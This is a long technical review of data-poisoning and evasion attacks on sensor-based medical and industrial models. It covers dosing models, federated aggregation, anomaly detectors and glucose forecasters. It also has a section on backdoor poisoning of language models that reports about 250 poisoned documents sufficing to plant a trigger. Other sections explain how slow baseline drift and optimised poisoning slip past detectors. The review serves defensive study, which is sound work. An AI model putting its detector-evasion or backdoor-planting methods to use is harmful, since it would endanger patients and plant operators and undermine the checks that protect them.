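| Model | Error without poison | Error with 2% poison | Fall in acceptable doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 22% |
| Ridge regression | 8.49 | 10.99 | 22% |
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | 21% |
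| Kernel ridge | 8.41 | 10.98 | 21% |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 14% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 11% |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | None (1% rise) |

Huber regression was almost unaffected. It counts large errors in proportion to their size instead of squaring them, so a record with an absurd dose has less influence. But when Jagielski and colleagues ran their optimised attack on house-price data, Huber regression did worse than an undefended ridge model. This is probably because records with high leverage pull the fitted line towards themselves, so their errors are no longer large. Both groups also developed training methods, TRIM and iTrim, that discard the worst-fitting records. These methods removed most of the damage in the groups' own tests.

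The 2% result is more worrying than the 20% result, even though the dose changed far less. One careless or malicious contributor could supply 2% of the training data, and a model whose typical error has grown by 29% may still look usable.

### From patient records to sensor readings

The warfarin data are clinical records with one row per patient, whereas a glucose monitor produces a stream of readings from one patient, each much like the one before.

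The same leverage arithmetic applies to any model that predicts numbers from numbers using least squares, including a simple glucose forecaster. In both warfarin attacks, the attacker is assumed to control the values that the model learns to predict from the false records. Someone who controls a glucose sensor also controls those values.

The size of the effect in the warfarin studies is not a guide to its size for insulin, because the inputs are different and an insulin controller can correct itself as new readings arrive. There is no reason to expect a 21% fall in acceptable insulin doses, even though one falsified week in a year of a patient's readings is close to the share that Müller and colleagues tested. Neither warfarin study gave the doses to patients, whose blood tests would have given doctors a chance to notice the mistake.

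In streaming data, the share of readings that are false can also differ from the share of training examples they affect. Suppose a forecaster uses the last 12 readings to predict the one 30 minutes ahead. Each false reading then appears in 13 training examples, 12 times as an input and once as the value to be predicted. If an attacker falsifies one reading in every 100, spread evenly, 13% of the examples contain an error. If the attacker instead falsifies a full week of five-minute readings, 2,016 false readings affect 2,033 examples, so the two rates are nearly equal. Studies of sensor data need to state which rate they mean.

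Physical limits help the defender more with sensor data than with clinical records. Warfarin doses can vary widely between patients, but blood glucose cannot jump from 80 to 300 mg/dL in five minutes. A check on the rate of change therefore removes many false records with high leverage, but it won't remove a slow drift that stays within the limits.

### Flipped labels and rare events

When a model sorts readings into categories, the dangerous category is often rare, so an attacker can mislabel most of it by poisoning a small share of the training data. For example, a training set might contain 100,000 heartbeats, of which 1,000 are abnormal and look alike. If an attacker labels 600 of the abnormal beats as normal, the overall poisoning rate is 0.6%, but 60% of the beats that look abnormal now have the label "normal". A model that follows the majority label will classify all the abnormal beats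 as normal. It will still classify 99% of heartbeats correctly, because 99% of them really are normal.

*Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues, 2026) compares how poisoned labels and other false data affect four kinds of model that detect attacks in the network traffic of connected devices. Label flipping did the most harm, cutting accuracy by up to 40%, while randomly generated outliers had milder effects. Logistic regression and deep neural networks were affected most. Random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, were more robust.

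Dividing the data into small groups probably protects decision trees, since a false label mainly affects the group that contains it. But the ranking may not hold for other attacks. In the warfarin tests, the neural network lost a smaller share of its acceptable doses than LASSO, ridge regression and elastic net did, although it was less accurate to begin with.

The comparison also gives little idea of how much data an attacker must poison, because Wulnye and colleagues do not report what share of the labels they flipped. A 40% fall in accuracy would be far more alarming if they had flipped 1% of the labels than if they had flipped 40%. Their data are records of network traffic, which can show that someone has attacked a device but not whether its sensor reads correctly.

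Their results before poisoning do illustrate the problem with rare events. On one dataset, the random forest had an accuracy of 99.29% but an F1 score of only 74.24%. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds. A team that monitored only accuracy would overestimate the model's performance even before an attack.

### Backdoors in sensor data

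Müller and colleagues also tried the quick corner attack of Jagielski and colleagues on a neural network. With 10% poison, the network's squared error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. Unpoisoned records seldom lie in the corners of the range, so a flexible model can learn the false answers there without changing its answers elsewhere. The attack therefore does little to raise such a model's average error, but it is very well suited to planting a backdoor.

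In sensor data, the trigger for a backdoor would be a pattern in the stream, such as a brief vibration in a motion sensor's trace. The attacker adds the pattern to some of the training examples and mislabels them. A fall detector might then learn that a fall accompanied by the vibration is not a fall. It would still detect ordinary falls, including all those in a clean test set. The attacker then needs to produce the vibration at the right moment, possibly through signal injection, which set off a backdoor in the experiments that Xiao and colleagues cite.

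A trigger in sensor data faces constraints that one in a text or image file doesn't. It has to survive the device's filters and keep its shape when software cuts the stream into examples. It also has to be rare in clean data. If climbing stairs produces the same vibration, thousands of clean records will contradict the poisoned ones, and any backdoor that still forms will go off by accident.

### Is it the number or the share that matters?

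Researchers disagree about how to measure the amount of poisoned data. Many express it as a share of the training data, which implies that collecting more clean data weakens the attack. Others argue that the number of poisoned examples matters and that adding clean data hardly helps. Both may be right about different attacks, as the dosing model can illustrate.

With a second input, z, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, the model becomes y = wx + vz. The honest records have x = 1, z = 0 and y = 1. Two poisoned records have x = 1, z = 1 and y = 0. Least squares fits all of them perfectly with w = 1 and v = −1, so the model gives the right dose unless the trigger is present, in which case it gives none. Adding more honest records doesn't change this, because z is 0 in all of them, so they contain no information about v.

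Many learning methods also penalise large weights, which can make the poisoned share matter again. The last column of the table shows the result of adding a penalty of 0.01v² to the average squared error. In every case, the right dose is 1 and two records are poisoned.

| Honest records | Poison at x = 5, no trigger: dose for everyone | Backdoor: dose when the trigger is present | Backdoor with a penalty: dose when the trigger is present |
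|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 980 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 9,800 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.98 |

An attack that aims to change everyone's dose has to outweigh the clean records, so its effect depends on the share of records that are poisoned. This is consistent with Müller and colleagues' results on 26 datasets, where the error of most models rose linearly with the poisoning rate and the squared error roughly doubled at 4%. A backdoor has no clean records to outweigh, so its strength may depend only on the number of poisoned examples, unless something in the training makes the model give less weight to rare patterns.

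The best evidence on how many poisoned examples an attack needs comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

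Model size and clean data grew together in most of these runs, so the larger models might have learned more from each document. Souly and colleagues helped rule out this explanation by keeping model size fixed and varying the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They did this in fine-tuning, where an existing model is trained further on a smaller dataset. The number of poisoned examples still determined whether the backdoor worked. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and a backdoor that switched the language of the answer, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes tested.

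However, the number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the model is trained. In one series of tests with 1,000 examples, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model. Further training on clean data also weakened the backdoors. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones need more poisoned examples.

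### Are 100 to 500 samples enough in medicine?

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to health care as a whole, and argues that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical model regardless of the size of its dataset, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. The success rate is how often an input containing the trigger produces the attacker's chosen behaviour. If this is right, a hospital with a million training images is no safer from poisoning than one with 10,000.

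Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 studies and ran no attacks themselves. They support the claim mainly with five of those studies. Three, by Souly and colleagues, Wan and colleagues, and Rando and Tramèr, concern language models. The other two are *BadNets*, by Gu and colleagues, and a 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues on "trojaning" neural networks.

Only part of this evidence bears on dataset size. Souly and colleagues varied dataset size, but their 100-document attack failed, so their results don't support the lower end of the range for training from scratch. They also note that earlier work on poisoning during fine-tuning, including the papers by Wan and colleagues and by Rando and Tramèr, did not examine how success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data. Those papers can show that a small number of samples worked on a particular dataset, but not that the same number would work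 on one a hundred times larger.

Abtahi and colleagues' table summarising the evidence also has some odd attributions. They cite Wan and colleagues for language models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, although those are the sizes that Souly and colleagues trained. They give the application as clinical documentation and diagnosis, but the conditions they list are standard language-processing datasets. They cite the 2018 paper for vision transformers, a design that dates from 2020. They refer to further studies in a supplement, so they may have other support, but the table isn't a reliable guide to what researchers have tested on medical data.

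For images, the claim has a further problem. Abtahi and colleagues cite Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, for the view that percentages are a poor measure of poisoning. That is a fair reading. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that success could depend strongly on the size of the dataset even when the percentage stayed the same. But they did not conclude that a few hundred samples are enough. They recreated four published attacks on image classifiers, with between 5 and 800 poisoned images, and found that success depended heavily on how the victim trained the model:

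- An attack with 50 poisoned images fell from 92% success to 51% when training included routine random flips and crops of the images.
- An attack with five poisoned images fell from 88% to 19% under the same change.
- A backdoor attack with 800 poisoned images fell from 69% to as low as 18% against a more commonly used type of network.

The backdoor attack usually failed against that network, even though it used more samples than Abtahi and colleagues say an attacker needs. The attack was demanding because the poisoned images had to look natural and could not show the trigger. Even so, it is hard to defend a single range of sample counts for every model and attack.

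Abtahi and colleagues explain the range by repetition. A model typically goes through its training data three to five times, so 250 poisoned samples result in 750 to 1,250 exposures. Repetition may well help an attacker, but it can't be the whole explanation, because backdoors still worked in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, which went through the data only once.

None of the six types of model in the table by Abtahi and colleagues learns from wearable or industrial sensor readings, so their evidence doesn't test the claim for the devices in this report. The result for these devices could differ in either direction. Sensor models are often tiny, like the 11-kilobyte network in the insulin trial, and a small model may have little capacity to learn a rare exception. But sensors produce examples very quickly. A glucose monitor generates 250 in under 21 hours, and a heart monitor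 records 250 beats in about four minutes.

If a few hundred examples were enough for sensor models too, one day of tampering with one patient's monitor could plant a backdoor in a model trained on thousands of patients. Dilution would then protect the model much less than the figures for a falsified week suggest. But a model would probably learn less from 250 consecutive glucose windows, which are nearly identical, than from the 250 documents, which contained different text.

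Researchers could settle the question by adapting the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues. They could keep a glucose or heartbeat model and the number of poisoned examples fixed while increasing the clean data from ten patients to a thousand. They would also need to compare poison from one patient with poison spread across many, because an attacker with access to a single sensor can poison only one patient's data.

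## What changes when devices go on learning after they are installed?

An attacker who controls one patient's sensor contributes very little to a model trained on thousands of patients, but when a model learns on the device, that sensor may supply all of its training data. The attacker doesn't need an account or access to a database, because the device turns whatever the sensor reports into training examples. Federated learning reduces one sensor's influence somewhat by combining updates from many devices or hospitals. But the server receives only the updates, so it can't check the readings behind them.

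### Why devices keep learning

Devices retrain to keep up with concept drift. As a machine's bearings wear, for example, a vibration monitor that never retrained would start to treat normal operation as abnormal. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites a comparison of two recordings from the same water-treatment test plant. The plant had changed so much between them that a detector trained on the older recording was useless on the newer one.

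Retraining on the device is quick and keeps private readings off the network, but it removes several chances to catch bad data. Developers who retrain centrally can compare one patient with another, test the new version on data they trust, and hold it back if it does badly. A monitor that updates itself in a plant room may have no trusted test data and nobody to approve the new version.

### Moving the baseline slowly

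The simplest learning detector keeps a baseline, b, and raises an alarm when a reading, x, is more than 3 units away from it. If the reading is closer than that, the detector accepts it and moves the baseline 1% of the way towards it:

new b = b + 0.01 × (x − b).

A false reading 30 units too high sets off the alarm at once. But if an attacker keeps every reading 2.9 units above the current baseline, the alarm stays silent and each reading raises the baseline by 0.029 units. After about 1,035 readings, or 3.6 days at one reading every five minutes, the baseline has risen by 30 units. The detector then treats a reading 30 units too high as normal, and it would raise an alarm if the sensor went back to reporting correct values.

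A faulty sensor can do the same thing without an attacker. A day has 288 five-minute readings, so a constant gap of 1 unit between reading and baseline moves the baseline by 2.88 units a day. If the sensor drifts by 5 units a day, the gap settles at about 1.7 and never reaches 3. Any drift slower than about 8.6 units a day goes unnoticed, however large the total error becomes.

A device can detect both problems by storing its baseline from installation as a fixed reference and raising an alarm when the current baseline is more than 10 units away from it. In the example, this happens after 345 readings, or about 29 hours. Preventing the baseline from rising by more than 10 units in total has a similar effect, because it limits the error an attacker can cause to 13 units before the ordinary alarm goes off. The cap has to apply to total movement, because a limit of 2 units a day would only stretch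 the attack to 15 days, and a learning rate of 0.1% would only stretch it to 36.

Neither measure distinguishes a false change from a real one. If the patient or the machine really has changed by more than 10 units, someone has to take an independent measurement and approve a new reference. The fixed reference is useless if the readings were already false when the device recorded it.

### How a faulty fan came to count as normal

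*Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector* (Ino, Yoshida and colleagues, 2024) reports a successful laboratory attack during installation. The poisoned system learns a machine's normal vibration and then monitors the machine for faults. The experiment used a cooling fan in place of a factory machine.

The system used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This one compressed 800 values for vibration at different frequencies into 10. An autoencoder trained only on normal vibration reconstructs normal vibration well and anything else badly, so the difference between the input and its reconstruction can serve as an anomaly score. To fit on a small device, the network trained only its last layer and learned from each new example without access to earlier ones. This saved memory, but it meant nobody could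 search the training data for poison afterwards unless another system had kept a copy.

Many machines have more than one normal state, such as a slow speed and a fast one. The system therefore included a drift detector, which compares the average of the training data with the average of recent data. When the distance between them exceeds twice the value measured at the end of training, the system starts a second autoencoder for the new state. Every autoencoder then tries to rebuild each new input, and the system uses the best result:

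anomaly score = min(e₁, e₂, …, eₖ),

where eₖ is the error of the k-th autoencoder. Adding an autoencoder can lower this score but never raise it. A single autoencoder trained on a fault is therefore enough to hide that fault, however good the others are.

Ino and colleagues glued two identical fans together under one accelerometer and put a weight on a blade of one of them to simulate a fault. Only the other fan, which represented normal operation, ran during the training phase. After the system had learned that fan's vibration, the researchers used sound to make the accelerometer's output resemble that of the unbalanced fan. The drift detector detected a new state, and the system trained a second autoencoder on it. They then turned off the sound and ended the training phase. When they later ran the unbalanced fan, the system classified it as normal. Without the attack, the same system had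 classified it as abnormal.

The same group had already poisoned a simpler version of the system, which had one autoencoder and no drift detector. The features that make the system more practical in a factory also made a new attack possible.

The demonstration took place under favourable conditions. The researchers knew which fault they wanted to hide and had recorded it in advance. They used audible sound because the sensor responded to it more strongly than to ultrasound, so a person nearby could have heard the attack. They set the alarm threshold by hand, ran the detector on a PC instead of an edge device, and did not report a success rate over repeated attempts. The attacker must also be active during the training phase, which the user starts and ends. Even so, the experiment covers the whole route from a false physical signal to a poisoned model, whereas the warfarin studies began with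 false records already in the dataset.

Ino and colleagues tested no countermeasures, but their scenario suggests a simple one. They assumed the user never looks at the training status. If the device displayed the number of normal states it had learned, a user who knows the fan has only one would have reason to investigate if the display showed two. This would help less with a machine that has a dozen normal states.

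### Hiding an attack on a water plant

Some industrial detectors are meant to detect attacks instead of worn parts. Kravchik and colleagues studied one such detector with data from a scaled-down water-treatment plant in Singapore, which recorded 51 sensor and equipment signals every second. The attacker controls one water-level sensor and wants to report a false level so that the controller overfills a tank or runs it dry. The detector would normally flag the false level because it doesn't fit the other signals, so the attacker first adds false levels to the data used for the detector's next retraining.

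This is the two-level problem from the warfarin attacks with two added conditions. The poisoned readings must not set off the alarm, because the plant retrains only on data that raised none. The retrained detector must also raise no alarms during normal operation, since a burst of false alarms would alert the staff. One method calculates how each change to the readings would affect the retrained model. The other starts from normal readings and moves step by step towards the planned attack, taking smaller steps whenever the alarm goes off. On the plant data, the second, simpler method did at least as well as the first.

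The researchers simulated seven attacks on the water-level sensors and tried to hide each from detectors that processed 2, 10, 20 or 30 readings at a time. With the simpler method, they hid six of the seven from all four detectors at the alarm thresholds used in this test. The seventh lowered the reported level by a millimetre a second. It was easy to hide at the detector's default threshold, but at half that threshold they could hide it only from the two-reading detector.

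The attacks often needed poisoned sequences longer than the original training data, whereas the weaker warfarin attack did its damage with 2% poisoned data. Someone who controls a sensor can supply that much more easily than someone who contributes to a shared dataset, because the sensor sends readings all day. But a long attack gives an operator more time to notice it, and Kravchik and colleagues point out that normal changes in the plant can undo the poisoning before the attacker uses it.

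They also tested three ways to make the attack harder:

- A lower alarm threshold made poisoning slower and sometimes impossible. The default allowed an error of 20% of a signal's normal range, and the researchers found that 5% would still have caused no false alarms on the plant data.
- A detector that looked at longer stretches of data was harder to poison. The F1 score for all the attacks in the recording fell only slightly, from 84.6% for single readings to 82.4% for stretches of 40.
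- Two detectors working side by side, one with short stretches and one with long, were the hardest to poison. On artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences to fool the short detector, 5 to fool the long one and 62 to fool both. The 62 sequences held over six times as much data as the original training set.

These results probably overstate how easy such an attack would be in a working plant. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew every detail of the detector, and they added the poison to recordings, which can't react. In a real plant, the controller responds to a false water level by changing the pumps and valves, and the other sensors pick up the effect. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extends the work with a simulated chemical plant that reacts to the false readings, and reports that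 these reactions make the attack harder.

Spare sensors may help less than a plant operator expects. Kravchik and colleagues argue that spare sensors protect against faults but not against a deliberate attack, because sensors in the same place usually have the same protection and the same supplier.

### Models that update with every example

Online learning goes further than periodic retraining by updating the model after every example. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested five tree-based online learners on network traffic from connected devices, not on sensor readings. When they flipped 40% of the labels, one learner's accuracy fell from 90% to 19% and another's from 94% to 29%. Two others stayed at 94.2%.

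The two stable learners may have been stable only because they had learned to predict the most common label, not because they were robust. Their scores match those of a model that always predicts that label, which would be right 94.2% of the time on this data. The most common label stays the same as long as fewer than half of the labels are false, so poisoning below that level would not change such a model's predictions. When the researchers flipped every label, the accuracy of both learners dropped to 5.8%, which is the share of the other class.

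The defence tested, adversarial training, adds training examples altered in the same way as the attacker's. Its results were erratic. One learner reached 91% accuracy when every label was false but only 11% when every label was right, probably because the defence also flips labels. With only two classes, flipping corrects false labels but corrupts right ones. The defence is of no use in a medical device because it performs worst when there is no attack.

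Nwokoye and colleagues also counted drift alarms, which could in principle reveal poisoning. For one learner, the most sensitive detector raised no alarms when the labels were clean and 15 when 40% of them were false. For another, it raised 13 in both cases. Drift alarms can also help the attacker, since many systems respond by resetting the model or, like the fan monitor, by starting a new one.

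### How a server combines updates

In federated learning, the server usually averages the updates it receives:

new w = w + p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + … + pₙΔₙ.

Here w stands for the model's settings, Δᵢ is the change to them that participant i sends, and pᵢ is that participant's weight, usually its share of the training data.

Suppose 100 devices are training a single setting, and their updates are averaged equally. Ninety-nine send +0.01 and one sends −2. The average is (99 × 0.01 − 2) / 100 = −0.0101, so one device has reversed the direction of learning. An attacker who controls that device's software can make it send any number, even if its data is accurate, which is called model poisoning.

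Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme updates. Clipping shrinks every update larger than a set limit. The coordinate median takes the middle value for each setting separately, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest. Krum works with whole updates. For each one, it adds the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of participants and f is the number of attackers the rule should withstand. It then uses only the update with the lowest total. In the example, each honest update has a total of 0, while the attacker's total is 97 × 2.01², or about 392.

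The last column of the table gives each rule's accuracy on a standard image-recognition task with 1,000 participants and no attack, as reported in *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021).

| Rule | Update used in the example | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.0101 | 86.6% |
| Clipping (limit of 0.02 in the example) | +0.0097 | 86.6% |
| Coordinate median | +0.01 | 84.2% |
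| Trimmed mean | +0.01 | 86.6% |
| Krum | +0.01 | 46.9% |
| Multi-Krum (averages several of the lowest-scoring updates) | +0.01 | 86.2% |

Krum reduces accuracy the most because it discards every update but one. That does no harm when all honest updates are the same, as in the example, but here the participants had different data.

### When an honest update looks hostile

Patients differ, so legitimate updates differ too. Suppose that three hospitals each send an update that raises a different setting by 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. Two of the three hospitals send 0 for every setting, so the median is always 0 and the model learns nothing, even though nobody has attacked it. Averaging would have raised each setting by 1/3.

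When a server combines devices' updates by taking the median, patients in a minority lose the most. If 90 users of an insulin pump are adults whose data produce an update of +0.01, and 10 are young children whose data produce −0.02, the median is +0.01 and the children's readings have no influence. The server cannot distinguish the children's updates from an attack by a tenth of the devices.

Differences between patients also make malicious updates harder to detect. In the "A Little Is Enough" attack, the attacker sends the average honest update shifted by a small multiple of the standard deviation, so it looks no more unusual than an honest outlier. The more the patients differ, the larger the standard deviation and the further the attacker can push the model.

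Malkani (2026), in the preprint *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured these effects on medical data divided between real hospitals or regions. A "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything. The study covers eight rules and more than 54,000 training runs, in which every participant took a turn as the attacker, alone and in pairs.

| Data | Participants | Largest share of the data | Attackers as a share of participants |
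|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records | 4 hospitals | 40.9% | 25% or 50% |
| Breast-cancer survival | 6 regions | 28.6% | 17% or 33% |
| Images of skin lesions | 6 centres | 53.4% | 17% or 33% |

Some of the rules don't work with so few participants. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 participants to withstand f attackers, so four hospitals are too few to withstand even one. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest of four values and averages the middle two, which makes it the same as the median. If two of the four hospitals are attackers, the honest ones are no longer in the majority and none of the robust rules is valid.

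Weighting by the amount of data caused a different problem. A weighted median is the value at which the running total of the weights passes one half, so a centre with 53.4% of the data always determines the result, whatever the other five send. When this centre attacked, rules that depend on such weights lost 16.1 to 25.1 percentage points of accuracy beyond what was lost by going without its honest data.

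Malkani separated those two losses by repeating each run without the attacking hospital. Robust rules that count every hospital equally kept out most of the poison but could not make up for the loss of the attacker's honest data. When the largest skin-lesion centre attacked, losing its honest images lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 points, and the attack itself lowered it by only 2.3 to 3.8. When the largest heart hospital attacked, losing its honest records lowered accuracy by 15.0 to 19.1 points, while the attack changed it by less than 3.

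The same rules gave less weight to honest hospitals with unusual updates. In the heart data, the hospital affected was the smallest, a Swiss one with 30 training patients. In the other two datasets, the larger participants tended to lose influence. Models trained elsewhere may not suit a hospital with unusual patients, which gives it good reason to join a federation, but robust aggregation can take away much of the benefit.

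These experiments used simple models and attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. They included no backdoors or wearable sensors. Readings from wearable sensors probably vary at least as much between people as hospital records do between hospitals.

In some newer defences, the server tests each update on a set of clean data it holds, instead of comparing participants with each other. *GuardFed* (2025) describes this approach as more resilient than the older statistical rules. The method in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) needs only an honest server and one honest participant, and it beat the median, trimmed mean and Krum on three standard sets of small images.

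This method would suit a federation of four hospitals, where an honest majority isn't guaranteed, but someone has to supply the clean data. For glucose monitors, those data would be sensor readings paired with blood tests taken at the same time, from patients as varied as those in the federation. If the clean data come only from adults, an honest update from a children's hospital will perform badly on them.

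### Do attackers control too few devices to matter?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that research on federated learning exaggerates the threat of poisoning. Published attacks often assume that the attacker controls up to 25% of the participants, which would be 250 million phones for a keyboard app with a billion installations. The researchers consider 0.1% a realistic maximum for an attacker who falsifies the data on the phones, and 0.01% for one who takes over the software and writes the model updates directly.

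At these shares, even plain averaging stayed fairly accurate. On the image task in the table above, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with false data and to 82.9% with false updates. On shopping records, it fell from 85.4% to 85.3% with false data and to 76.4% with false updates. Clipping, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum kept the loss to 1 point or less. Limiting how much data each device may contribute was also effective against false data. The results for a third dataset, of handwritten characters, are harder to use because the paper gives the loss from false updates as 10 points in its introduction and about 2 in a later section.

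Much of this protection for phones comes from random selection. The server picks a few dozen phones for each round of training, so most rounds include no attacker. If it picks 50 and 0.01% of all phones are hostile, each round has about a 0.5% chance of including at least one attacker, or two or three rounds in 500. In a small federation of hospitals, every hospital takes part in every round. If one hospital in a federation of four is hostile, the attacker is present in every round and makes up 25% of the participants, the smallest possible share above zero.

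For institutions, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue instead that an attacker is unlikely to control one for as long as training takes, because hospitals and banks sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. They therefore tested only false data from users, which had no effect. But they spread the users over 50 institutions and attribute the result to the large number of honest ones. A federation of four to six hospitals doesn't have that protection, so the result is weak evidence that false data would have no effect there.

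The argument from contracts is reasonable for deliberate attacks, but it doesn't cover faults. A hospital that reports glucose in the wrong units, or calibrates its thermometers against a bad reference, sends false updates in every round without anyone breaking in. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves observe that, from the server's side, an untargeted attack is no different from an arbitrary failure.

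Faults also weaken the argument that large numbers of connected sensors are hard to poison. The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic reflect the cost of taking over phones, for instance by buying them at about $25 each, but a manufacturing defect can affect a whole batch of sensors. If a defective component ends up in 5% of a maker's glucose monitors, the share of false data is 50 times the higher limit. Someone inside the company could tamper with as many devices on purpose. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that such a person could probably take over the server too and wouldn't need to poison anything, which is fair but doesn't address accidental defects.

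Their experiments also cover only attacks that lower accuracy for everyone. Targeted attacks matter more for a person whom someone wants to harm, and they can succeed with far fewer malicious participants. In earlier work that Shejwalkar and colleagues cite, a single attacker made a model trained by plain averaging misclassify one chosen example every time. Shejwalkar and colleagues also cite clipping as a defence against targeted attacks, but neither they nor Malkani tested clipping against a targeted attack in a federation of four to six hospitals.

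## What harm have false readings done, in tests and in use?

The known injuries from false readings in medicine come mainly from faulty or biased sensors, not from attacks. Laboratory attacks show what an attacker could do under particular conditions, without injuring anyone. People have also deliberately falsified sensor readings outside the laboratory, but there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone doing so to poison a life-critical model's training data.

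### An attack on a glucose forecaster

In 2024, Elnawawy and colleagues attacked a model that predicts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. This was evasion, because the model was already trained. They tried to make it predict high glucose for patients whose glucose was normal or low, so that a dosing system would recommend unneeded insulin.

The test used OhioT1DM, a public dataset of people with type 1 diabetes. Each of the six patients had eight weeks of records, with about 10,000 samples for training and 2,500 for testing. DreaMed keeps its app's model confidential, so the researchers used a published neural network. They trained some versions of it on one patient's data and another on data from all six. Before the attack, the versions' typical error averaged 18.3 mg/dL.

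The attacker could change the glucose monitor's readings and could see, but not change, the records of meals and insulin doses. Software searched for false readings that would raise the forecast. These had to be between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient, or between 180 and 499 mg/dL after a meal. The upper limit was the highest value in the dataset. The table shows how often the attack produced a high forecast for individual patients.

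| True glucose | Situation | Least affected patient | Most affected patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

The false readings started at the same level that counted as a high forecast, so even a program that simply repeated the latest reading would have given a false high forecast almost every time. The results therefore mostly show what happens when a system accepts sensor readings without checking them, not necessarily a flaw in the network.

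The success rate also counts a forecast of 130 mg/dL the same as one of 300. Suppose a fasting patient's true glucose is 100 and the system gives a simple correction dose aimed at 110. A forecast of 130 leads to a dose that lowers glucose by 20, to a safe 80. A forecast of 300 leads to a dose meant to lower glucose by 190, almost twice the patient's actual level. Elnawawy and colleagues warn of a potentially fatal overdose, which is plausible only in the second case.

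The researchers altered readings in a dataset and did not measure any doses. They used no pump or human subjects, and relied on earlier research for the claim that an attacker could alter readings over Bluetooth. In practice, a dose limit might stop the overdose, or the patient might notice something was wrong. The incubator experiment came closer to physical harm because the interference changed the temperature of a real cabin.

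### Patients who are harder to protect

*Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to six more patients and tested a defence, an anomaly detector that checks each reading before the forecaster uses it.

A detector trained on all 12 patients missed more false readings from a patient whose glucose was often outside the normal range than from one whose glucose was steadier. This makes sense because a false reading of 250 stands out in someone who rarely reaches 180 but looks ordinary in someone who often reaches 250. So the detector gave less protection to the patient whose diabetes was already harder to control.

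The researchers then tried training the detectors only on the patients who were hardest to attack. They gave each manipulated forecast a risk score:

risk = S × (forecast under attack − normal forecast)².

S is a weight for the kind of mistake, set at 64 when a low forecast becomes high and 8 when a high forecast becomes low. The researchers used these scores to sort the patients into two groups and trained three detectors on the three least vulnerable patients. In the table, recall is the share of false readings that a detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The changes are relative to training on all 12 patients.

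| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (compares a reading with similar examples) | Up 27.5% | Down 5% |
| One-class support vector machine (draws a boundary around normal data) | Up 16.8% | Up 7.5% |
| MAD-GAN (a neural network) | Still 100%, with 75% less training data | About the same |

For example, a relative increase of 27.5% would raise recall from 60% to 76.5%, so many attacks could still go undetected. MAD-GAN's perfect recall also warrants some caution, because a detector that raised an alarm at every reading would have 100% recall.

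Choosing three patients at random did not work as well, so the improvement didn't come only from using less data. But the researchers chose the patients by simulating the same kind of attack they later used to test the detectors, so a different attack might produce a different ranking. They also used only one dataset and had no diabetes specialists to help set the weights.

The weights determine which patients count as vulnerable. An attack that raises a forecast from 60 to 200 scores 64 × 140², or about 1.25 million, while one that lowers a forecast from 200 to 60 scores an eighth of that. Falsely high readings can kill faster because they lead to too much insulin, but the largest set of injuries in this section is linked to sensors that read too low.

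### Hiding objects from a moving car

Driving experiments have come closer to real conditions than the glucose studies. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance* (2025), Sato and colleagues used lasers to make objects disappear from a car's lidar data. The car was travelling at 60 km/h and the attack began from up to 110 metres away, whereas earlier experiments had mostly used stationary or slow targets.

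The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time and lasted until the car was about 20 metres away, roughly its stopping distance from that speed under hard braking. The researchers also attacked a vehicle running widely used self-driving software. Both were evasion attacks. The results don't measure a crash rate for commercial driverless cars, many of which also use cameras and radar.

### The FreeStyle Libre 3 recall

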